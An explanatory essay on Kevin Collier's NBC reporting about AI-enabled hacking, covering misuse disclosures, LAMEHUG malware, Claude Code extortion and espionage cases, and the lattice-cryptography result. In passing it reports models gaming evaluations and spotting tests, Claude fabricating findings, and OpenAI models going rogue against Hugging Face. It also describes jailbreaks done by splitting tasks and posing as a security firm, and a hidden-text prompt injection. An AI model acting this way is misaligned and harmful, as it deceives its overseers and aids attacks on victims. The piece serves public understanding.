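# Kevin Collier's NBC News reporting on AI-enabled hacking and AI security

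## Who Kevin Collier is and how he covers AI

Kevin Collier is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity, privacy and technology policy for NBC News. Since 2023 he has also covered how hackers use AI, what AI companies report about the misuse of their products, and how secure those products are. People who follow AI risk read him because some of those risks now fall within the subjects he covers.

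Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text that respond to instructions and write prose or code. They are also good at some of what hackers do. By April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was holding back its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose a tiered release for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. In August OpenAI delayed another model, Astra, out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The danger of a new model now depended partly on whether it could help people break into computer systems, and cybersecurity reporters have long experience investigating who was behind a break-in and what evidence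 shows it.

### From the Daily Dot to NBC News

Kevin Collier spent four years at ESPN The Magazine and four as a senior politics reporter at the Daily Dot, an online news site, according to *NBC News hires Collier for biz/media/tech team* (Roush, 2020). He left the Daily Dot in March 2016, according to *Kevin Collier*, his old author page on the site. He then covered privacy and security for Vocativ, another news site, until it laid off its whole editorial staff to focus on video.

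In the summer of 2017 he wrote for The Daily Beast, where he reported in June that the US Department of Homeland Security insisted no one had hacked actual votes but admitted it had never run an audit to check. Mic reported that BuzzFeed News hired him later that summer as a cybersecurity correspondent on its national security desk.

BuzzFeed News disbanded the national security desk in January 2019, according to CNN (2019), but that report does not name Collier, so it does not establish when he left. He also worked for CNN. Roush gives no dates for that job, but it must fall between the BuzzFeed hiring and early 2020, because Mic reports that he joined BuzzFeed from Vocativ. Fortune's *Kevin Collier* lists four bylines between 28 January and 4 March 2020, on spyware aimed at a New York Times reporter, the app behind the Iowa caucus failure, local governments' ransomware defences, and a Chinese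 company's purported evidence of CIA hacking.

NBC's hiring of Collier became public on 6 April 2020. He was hired to cover national security, cybersecurity and disinformation, with some work for the network's Vote Watch team. InfoconDB's *Kevin Collier* lists his appearances at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference, on a ransomware panel in 2021 and a transport security panel in 2023. The 2023 panel included Jen Easterly and David Pekoske, who then ran the federal agencies for cybersecurity and for transport security, respectively.

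Collier returned from parental leave in about August 2026, so a gap in his bylines before then is not evidence of what he thought of the many news events in those months.

### The Guccifer 2.0 emails

Collier's best-known early work, which was not about AI, shows how he tests a hacker's account of himself. In June 2016 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, disclosed that hackers had broken into its network. The security firm CrowdStrike blamed two Russian government groups. Within about a day, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed responsibility, said he was a Romanian acting alone, and began sending documents to journalists. He later said he had also given WikiLeaks the more than 19,000 DNC emails it published on 22 July. If he was lying, the leak looked less like activism and more like an influence operation, which is a covert campaign,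 often run by a state, to shape opinion in another country.

Collier had corresponded by email with the Guccifer 2.0 persona, and he gave the exchange to ThreatConnect, a security firm in Virginia. ThreatConnect's *Guccifer 2.0* (2016) describes how the firm traced the emails. Guccifer 2.0 had used a free AOL account, and the email's header, a block of technical data about its route, included the internet address he sent it from. He could not have faked this address, because AOL's own system had written it into the header. The address belonged to a French hosting company. Its server presented an encryption key whose fingerprint matched six other addresses, one of which had hosted a domain belonging to Elite VPN, a Russia-based service that hides its customers' locations. ThreatConnect's analysts opened an account with Elite VPN and found the same fingerprint on every French server it offered,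 but ordinary customers could not select the address in Collier's email.

A skilled hacker would be unlikely to choose AOL, a free webmail service that reveals the sender's address, and ThreatConnect concluded that the people writing to journalists were propagandists, "not really hackers". There were also reasons to doubt the persona's story. He claimed to have broken in during the summer of 2015 through a software flaw that did not exist until that December, as The Daily Beast reported, and he had refused to speak Romanian in an interview. Vocativ was the first to publish the findings.

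The emails were good evidence that Guccifer 2.0 was not who he said he was, but weaker evidence of who he was. Anyone can rent a Russian VPN, and ThreatConnect corrected its description of the Elite VPN site as Russian-language because the site also offered an English translation. The same French address had turned up in dating scams in 2014 and password-guessing attacks in 2015, so the persona may not have been its only user. The Daily Beast wrote that the firm had traced him to a server in Russia, but the server was in France. IBTimes UK noted at the time that it is almost impossible to be fully certain who is behind a hack.

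Joe Uchill, a reporter at The Hill, soon gave ThreatConnect more evidence from his own correspondence with the persona. The Hill's *Evidence mounts linking DNC email hacker to Russia* reports that a message from a different email account had come through the same VPN address. ThreatConnect said this strengthened, but did not confirm, its suspicion that the address was for the persona's exclusive use.

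Two years later, the part of the finding about Russia looked solid. Ackerman and Poulsen (2018), in *'Lone DNC Hacker' Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up*, identified the persona as an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, based on one lapse in his precautions. In July 2018 the US government charged 12 Russian operatives. Heavy (2016), in an article it later updated, quotes the indictment's allegation that they invented a "lone Romanian hacker" to undermine the claims of Russian responsibility. The "not really a hacker" part is less certain, because an intelligence officer may or may not know how to break into a network.

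### The vocabulary of the beat

An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions. An agent asked to repair a program can open the files, run the code, read the error message and try again. Hackers can use the same process to break into computer systems.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in. Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have used one that did not exist at the time of the hack. Finding vulnerabilities also helps defenders, but repairing them carries risks. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that federal officials and lawmakers think a rush to patch flaws discovered by AI, rather than any attack, probably fuelled the major technology outages of late 2026.

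Attackers also target AI products themselves. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should refuse, for instance by framing a request for malicious code as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker might, for example, use white text on a white web page to instruct an assistant to forward its user's email. Red teamers attack a system, with permission, to find its flaws. Fortune (2025) interviewed ethical hackers who do this to AI models, and they said securing AI is far from easy.

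A misuse disclosure is a report in which an AI company describes how hackers, spies or fraudsters used its models. A typical one might describe a gang that wrote scam emails with a chatbot until the company closed its accounts. No company can write such a report about an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it where its maker can't monitor it. Both attackers and defenders use these models. After rogue OpenAI models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face in 2026, the leading US models were no use to Hugging Face because their guardrails did not distinguish attackers from defenders. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*.

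### What his evidence can show

Collier bases his AI coverage on disclosures by companies and governments, interviews with security specialists, and tests that NBC News ran itself. How far to trust any of his judgements, including the one he made in August 2025 about hackers' use of AI, depends a great deal on which of these sources he based it on.

A reporter held the original Guccifer 2.0 emails and could give them to an expert of his choosing, which is usually not possible with evidence of AI misuse. When a hacker misuses a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the conversation log, which the AI company holds. The company decides which cases to publish, how much of each log to quote and whether to name the victims. Its disclosures are therefore often the only way to learn that misuse happened, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens, because the company sees only the users it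 catches on its own models. If it reports twice as many cases as the year before, hackers may have doubled their use of AI, or the company may have become better at detecting misuse.

Companies' motives also matter, and they can be mixed. A report that criminals find a model useful both embarrasses its maker and advertises the model's power. Admissions that hurt a company deserve more credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July 2026 and then said it had stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems, which it had little reason to invent. The open letter that OpenAI, Anthropic and others published in August is weaker evidence. It warns of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", and its signatories, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), include cybersecurity companies and cloud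 providers, some of which sell those defences. They may well be right, but signatures from firms with a similar stake count for less than the same number of independent opinions.

Governments have intelligence that no company or reporter can get, and they tend to publish their conclusions without it. Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* that an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. This warning is a forecast and can't be treated as a record of an attack. Reassurance from officials needs the same care. The explanation that Starks reported for the outages may be correct, but Collier's 2017 article on the Department of Homeland Security describes an official denial that no investigation supported.

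Interviews with specialists can make up for some of this. People who investigate break-ins can tell a reporter whether a method in a company's report is new or whether criminals did the same thing years ago without AI. But specialists disagree, and many have something to sell. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the cybersecurity firm Abundant Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026 that AI had become "powerful enough to automate hacking" within the previous six months and would change cybercrime forever. A month later, the experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, disputed "AI doomer" accounts and argued that established security controls could largely manage the threat. Both could be right, since an automated attack can still fail against a well-maintained network. But a news story quoting only Saxe would leave a very different impression from one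 quoting only Johnson's experts, so it matters whom Collier interviews and whether he discloses their commercial interests.

NBC's own tests, such as its attempts to jailbreak commercial models, are the closest thing in his AI coverage to the 2016 emails. The journalists choose the prompts, see the answers themselves, and can show both to an outside expert. A successful jailbreak proves that a particular safeguard failed on a particular day, but not that criminals use the same trick, that the answer would work in practice, or that the weakness remains after the company has read the story.

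A model's refusal is weaker evidence than a successful attempt to get around its safeguards, because the tester may have missed the right prompt or the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when they are being evaluated, so testers have to guess how a model would act when it does not detect a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports this as a problem for professional evaluators, who have far more time with a model than a newsroom does.

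## The case that hackers now use AI

In August 2025 Collier reported that hackers of "seemingly every stripe" had begun using AI tools. He counted cybercriminals, spies, researchers and corporate defenders among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*. He said he had "rolled [his] eyes for years" at such claims.

Collier's judgement about who uses LLMs needs less evidence than a claim that AI has made hackers more successful, because a fraudster who has ChatGPT correct his grammar counts as a user even if nobody falls for the email. In the article, Collier also called LLMs "still error-prone" and quoted Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying she had not "seen anybody find something novel" with AI. Nathaniel Mott, who wrote about the article for Tom's Hardware, still thought it too early to declare an era of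 AI hacking.

Researchers and defenders advertise their use of AI, so there is little dispute about that part of Collier's judgement. Xbow, a startup, built an AI that in June 2025 topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Most of the evidence that spies and criminals use AI comes from misuse disclosures. It is unclear which of these disclosures Collier covered, but they are the best test of whether he was right.

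### State hackers try ChatGPT

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five hacking groups linked to governments had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft already tracked these groups and knew some of the infrastructure they used. It shared what it knew with OpenAI, which closed the accounts it could connect to the groups. The table combines information from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

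| Group | Country | What it asked the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of experts on North Korea; text probably meant for phishing emails; explanations of publicly known vulnerabilities |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists; help with code and with avoiding detection |
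| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Information on intelligence agencies and public figures; translation of technical papers; help with coding errors |

Almost all of this was preparation, and people still did the hacking. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious. The most worrying use, which appears only in Microsoft's account, was Charcoal Typhoon's request for help with the kind of commands hackers use once they are inside a network. Even so, Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" attacks that relied on AI, and OpenAI said GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental" help beyond existing non-AI tools.

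Outsiders could not read the conversations. The two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are business partners and worked from shared information. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in describing the help as small.

Independent research from the same month pointed the same way, though. In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) examined what LLMs could add to each phase of a cyberattack. They also ran an experiment in June 2023 in which people with varying technical experience attempted hacking exercises using either ChatGPT or search engines. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code faster, but it also gave them wrong answers that they were ill-equipped to catch. Hamin and Scott found no evidence yet that an LLM could complete several phases of an attack without a human.

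Little had changed by the autumn. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published in October, describes a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter that asked ChatGPT about vulnerabilities while sending malicious emails to OpenAI's own staff. The security firm Proofpoint supplied a copy of one of the emails, so part of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. Another group, CyberAv3ngers, asked for the default passwords of industrial devices. Public reporting ties it to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and it is known for attacks on industrial equipment, including water systems. Hackers previously used search engines to find much of the information the group wanted.

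### Influence operations with small audiences

Propagandists began using LLMs at about the same time. Outsiders can check more of this evidence because influence operations have to post publicly, and anyone who finds the posts can see how many likes they got.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) describes five such operations: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one by a commercial company in Israel. According to the report, operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages, make up names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix simple code. Some had the models write replies to their own posts so that the posts would look popular. People still ran the operations, and some carelessly published the models' refusal messages on social media and their own websites.

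OpenAI rated the reach of the five operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6 (highest). None scored above 2, the level at which an operation is active on several platforms but has not broken through to real communities. OpenAI assigned these scores itself, but The Record noted that Meta had recently reached a similar conclusion about inauthentic activity on its own platforms. Meta's conclusion is useful support because Meta can see how users respond to posts, which OpenAI mostly can't.

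Operations that covered elections had similar results. By October 2024 OpenAI had disrupted four networks that produced at least some election content. A Rwandan network wrote only about elections, while an Iranian one covered the US election along with Gaza, Venezuela and Scottish independence. The other two produced some content about elections in India and the European Union. OpenAI placed all four in Category Two of the same scale, and in the Iranian, Rwandan and European cases most of the posts it identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. In the October report, the deceptive activity that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

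The Iranian case has the best corroboration because three companies with different views of the operation each found part of it. Microsoft exposed a set of websites, which led OpenAI to related ChatGPT accounts. Those accounts produced posts for X and Instagram, and Meta then publicly tied the Instagram account to an Iranian campaign it had caught in 2021.

Not every operation had negligible reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes an operation, apparently from China, that placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. This was the first time such an operation had done so, and it did not depend on likes because the outlets already had readers. The evidence for Collier's claim that AI is being used is good in this area, but little evidence supports the fear that AI-written propaganda would swing the 2024 elections.

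### Malware that asks a model for commands

Forest Blizzard, the Russian group that had asked about radar, is also known as APT28. By the summer of 2025, investigators had linked it to a program that ran on a victim's computer and contacted an LLM by itself.

Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported the program in July 2025 and named it LAMEHUG. The attackers emailed it to government bodies from a hijacked account, posing as a ministry representative. Opening the attachment started the program, which collected basic information about the computer, copied documents from common folders and sent them to the attackers, according to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025).

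Malware usually contains the commands it runs. LAMEHUG instead contained plain-language descriptions of what the attackers wanted, sent them to an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, and ran whatever commands came back. The AI only wrote the commands. People chose the targets, wrote the descriptions and sent the emails, and a fixed list of commands could have stolen the same documents. LAMEHUG was new because no person typed the request to the model during the attack.

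The evidence in this case is stronger than in the chatbot disclosures because investigators could analyze the program itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. Google's analysts saw APT28 use it against Ukraine in June, and it was the first malware they had seen query an LLM in a live operation. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, also lists it as the first known malware of its kind.

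The evidence has gaps. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA linked the malware to APT28 with only "moderate confidence" and gave no rationale. Google did not confirm that the LLM function worked reliably in practice, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

Collier used the case in his August article. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that Russian hackers had built AI into malware that would automatically search for "sensitive files to send back to Moscow". This goes a little further than the account from Ukraine's CERT-UA, which describes a program that gathered documents by file type and folder, with no sign that the AI judged which were sensitive.

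Other hackers were trying similar things. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with new AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. The other two were experiments, including one that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google found that this one could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

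### One criminal and a coding agent

LAMEHUG used a model to generate a few commands. In late August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, the AI agent it sells to programmers, to carry out most of an extortion scheme.

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included his preferred methods and a false claim that he was testing networks with their owners' permission. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the agent then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords, helped him move through the networks he had entered, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It copied sensitive data and sorted it by its potential value. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a tailored ransom note for each one. Anthropic gives the range of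 demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but says elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000.

How much the human did is harder to establish. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But three months later, when Anthropic presented a more dramatic case, it said people in the August case had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". The later description is probably safer to rely on, since Anthropic no longer had a reason to make the August case sound unprecedented.

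Reports of the number of victims also became more definite as the story spread. Anthropic wrote that the operation was "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations in the previous month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Daily Express' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in unprecedented cybercrime spree* (2025), which relays NBC's coverage, reports that the hacker infiltrated and extorted at least 17 over three months. Outsiders had little evidence to settle the matter because Anthropic named no victims, did not report whether anyone paid, and illustrated the case with simulated ransom notes instead of the originals.

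*Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies* (Cawley, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Klein telling NBC that "determined actors sometimes attempt to evade our systems through sophisticated techniques". Neither Cawley nor the Daily Express names the NBC reporter, so Collier may or may not have conducted the interview.

The rest of Anthropic's August report matters about as much to Collier's judgement as the extortion case. It also covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, a seller of ransomware who relied on AI to write it, and a romance scam bot. The security firm CrowdStrike had warned about the North Korean scheme earlier that month, according to Tom's Hardware. These criminals are very different, and some had few technical skills. Anthropic found that the North Korean workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks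 or write professional messages without AI.

### A suspected Chinese campaign

The strongest evidence that spies use AI for the attack itself came in November 2025, after Collier had made his judgement. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in mid-September it had detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. It believes the group is sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

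The operators first had to jailbreak Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. Software they had built then assigned these tasks to several copies of Claude, collected the results and moved the attack to its next phase. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data for anything of intelligence value. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software.

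People chose the targets and approved the important steps: the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than anyone could type. That is good evidence of automation. But the percentage doesn't account for how much each decision mattered, and a person can choose a government agency as a target in very little time.

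Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* described the attack Anthropic uncovered as the first documented "fully automated cyberattack", although Anthropic had said only that it ran largely without human intervention. Former officials and security executives told the public to take the case seriously. Chris Krebs, who once ran the main US cybersecurity agency, wrote that other companies' models were "likely being similarly abused". These experienced people found the account plausible, but they were reacting to the disclosure and had not investigated the break-ins. Anthropic named none of the targets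 and did not publish its reasons for blaming China.

The change since February 2024 is large even if Anthropic's percentage is somewhat too high. At that time, Hamin and Scott had found no evidence that an LLM could get through several phases of an attack without a human, and the Chinese groups in Microsoft's disclosure were asking for translations and help with scripts. In autumn 2025, according to Axios, cybersecurity experts still thought fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. This kind of hacking has also spread beyond well-funded spies. In 2026 an amateur used Claude and OpenAI agents to hack 14 companies, according to OODA Loop's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

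## The case that the danger is exaggerated

The first critics of Collier's August 2025 article accepted that hackers had started using AI, but thought he overstated how much it mattered. In Tom's Hardware, Nathaniel Mott argued that AI was mostly a "force multiplier" that sped up people who already knew what they were doing. He agreed it was useful for summarising documents and for helping North Korean workers get jobs under false identities, but doubted it could do sophisticated security research on its own. He also pointed out that nobody knew whether the Russian malware used against Ukraine had collected any worthwhile intelligence.

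Mott relied partly on one of Collier's own sources, Google's Heather Adkins. She told NBC that she had seen nobody find anything "novel" with AI and that it was "just kind of doing what we already know how to do", though she expected that to change. Mott found this forecast less convincing, because people have been promising since the 1960s that AI will soon get past its limits. Google was already using AI to discover vulnerabilities, so Adkins was probably talking about new methods or new kinds of flaw. An attacker can still break in through a previously unreported vulnerability of a familiar kind.

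Mott's other evidence came from curl, an open-source project whose code runs in more than 20 billion devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20 percent of the security reports it received in 2025 were AI "slop", and that by early July only about 5 percent had proved to be real vulnerabilities. Curl received about two reports a week, so it got roughly ten pieces of slop and two or three reports of real flaws in half a year.

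The 5 percent figure covers all the reports, about three quarters of which were neither slop nor genuine, so it isn't AI's success rate. Stenberg said the share of valid reports had fallen significantly from previous years, and AI is a plausible cause. But his figures mostly describe careless users. Someone who sends curl a false report loses almost nothing, while Stenberg has to spend time checking it. A criminal can test 20 flaws suggested by an AI, discard the 19 that fail and break in with the one that works.

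Another critic objected that using an LLM is not the same as hacking with AI. The dispute is mainly about this distinction. If "AI hacking" means any use of AI by hackers, Collier was right in August 2025 and could have said the same a year earlier. If it means attacks that AI largely carries out, there was too little public evidence at the time, and Mott was right to call the claim early. Collier's text made the broader claim, but the phrase "the era of AI hacking has arrived", which Tom's Hardware quoted in its headline, suggests the narrower one.

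### How both readings fared in 2026

Mott's position became harder to defend within months, when Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability, a type of flaw that is valuable to attackers because no patch exists yet. Mott had written that AI "hasn't found many interesting vulnerabilities on its own". But criminals were using the AI in this case, so the incident fits the broad reading better than the narrow one.

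The July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is closer to the narrow reading. TechSpot lists it among several incidents of AI agents "going rogue". It is strong evidence that AI can carry out an attack, but Collier's judgement was about what hackers do with AI, and the intrusion is poor evidence of that because no criminals were involved.

Evidence from the autumn gave a better idea of ordinary crime. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as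 Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The British agency also said that the attacks were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is close to what Mott meant by a force multiplier. His point about novelty has held up fairly well, except for Google's May case, but his point about automation has held up badly. Attacks can still do more harm without being novel. If an attack costs a tenth as much, criminals can afford to try many more organisations, including small ones that were not worth the effort before and that often lack good security practice.

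### Collier's own objections to alarm

By late 2026 Collier himself was posting short objections on social media to some claims about AI that he considered alarmist or misleading. These posts are known only from copies on an aggregator. Some copies are cut short, so their dates are approximate and they may omit some of his reasoning.

In one post he called an Axios story about AI agents in banking misleading. That criticism of the story's framing can be fair even if the subject deserves attention. Someone who shared the story's concern could point out that an agent handling money may have to read invoices and emails from strangers. Any of these could contain a prompt injection, and a bank can't always recover a payment after sending it. Whether this is a serious danger depends on what the agent may do without a person's approval.

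His other two objections, about encryption and about human extinction, are easier to test because many specialists have written about the same questions.

### The quantum attack on newer encryption

Rumours circulated at the end of November 2026 that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the Guardian reported on 28 November that leading AI companies were withholding significant findings in cryptography. Anthropic published its papers two days later. Collier said the attack they described posed no practical threat.

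Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a large enough one could solve the older of these problems. Nobody has built one that large, but cryptographers have been preparing replacements, called post-quantum encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved several, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

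Both standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given point is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. Their designers built the lattices from algebraic blocks with a special structure to make the system more efficient. Cryptographers call the size of each block its degree, *n*, and the number of blocks the rank, *k*. Other lattice systems lack this structure, which makes them less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

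Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. Its running time is roughly *n* raised to the power of log *n* multiplied by a factor that depends on *k*. When *k* is fixed, this is "quasi-polynomial", so the time grows far more slowly with block size than cryptographers had expected.

As a simplified example, suppose an attack took exactly *n* to the power log *n* steps, using logarithms to base 2. With *n* at 256 it would need 2⁶⁴ steps, and doubling *n* to 512 would raise this only to 2⁸¹. An attack that took 2 to the power *n* steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Larger blocks would therefore add much less security against the first attack than against the second.

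The example leaves out the factor that depends on *k*, and such factors are largely why the real attack is hopelessly slow. The standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also gain extra security by adding more blocks while keeping *n* at 256, whereas the new algorithm's advantage comes mainly as blocks get larger.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It estimated that breaking the smallest versions of the two standards would in practice take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even under assumptions that favour the attacker.

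The number of operations determines whether better hardware could make the attack practical. If a machine had performed a billion billion operations every second since the universe began, its total would have only 36 digits. Making the machine a trillion times faster would add just 12 digits. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation than Anthropic's, and even those are far out of reach. Someone with a large quantum computer who wanted to break ML-KEM would have no reason to use the new algorithm.

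Collier was therefore right about the practical threat, and the evidence for his view is unusually good. Anyone can read these papers, unlike the chat logs behind a misuse disclosure, and CIRG made its own estimate of the cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT also said the work would not threaten today's encryption. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* that experts said the attack might never be usable.

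Exaggerating the threat could also have made people less safe. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older systems than this attack needs. An organisation that stopped the move out of fear would be keeping the weaker encryption. Ryan advises those who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to expose data by making a mistake while hurriedly changing keys.

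The best reply to Collier comes from Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who also saw no imminent danger. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) argued that the result was a huge development in codebreaking and that the rumours were based on a real discovery. The attack was impractical because of its large constants, the fixed multipliers that a growth formula leaves out, but he wrote that "constants can be and very often are improved". He had long asked why the standards used structured lattices, when a less structured problem with longer keys would be less likely to have a clever solution.

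Aaronson wrote most of this before he could read the paper. He later qualified it in an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). The resources the attack needs also grow exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, he noted, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce them. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but does not know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

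There are other reasons not to dismiss the result. CIRG mentions a separate, recent line of attack on structured lattices, based on work by OpenAI, that runs in slightly less than exponential time and needs no quantum computer. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum digital signatures. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, likewise saw no immediate threat but wrote that it was urgent to prepare for quantum computers. Progress like this matters most for information that must stay secret for decades, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and wait for a better attack.

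In a passage about the HAWK attack that Willison (2026) posted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new encryption. If AI systems fail to break a scheme after serious attempts, people will have more reason to trust it. Anthropic's November papers provide some evidence of this kind. Its models found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some other results strengthened the theory behind them.

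### Extinction within a decade

Collier also said, probably in September 2026, that he could not conceive of AI killing everyone within a decade, though he allowed that it could cause mass death and the collapse of civilisation. He was probably responding to a post on 8 September by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views when Fortune (2026) reported on it.

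The next day Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's work on making AI do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others are more certain, including Nate Soares, the subject of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

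Many people suspected that such warnings were a way to promote regulation or raise the share prices of AI companies. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that many AI researchers seriously believe this and have been thinking and writing about it since the mid-2000s, well before there was a product to advertise. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate that nobody can check the way CIRG checked the cost of an attack.

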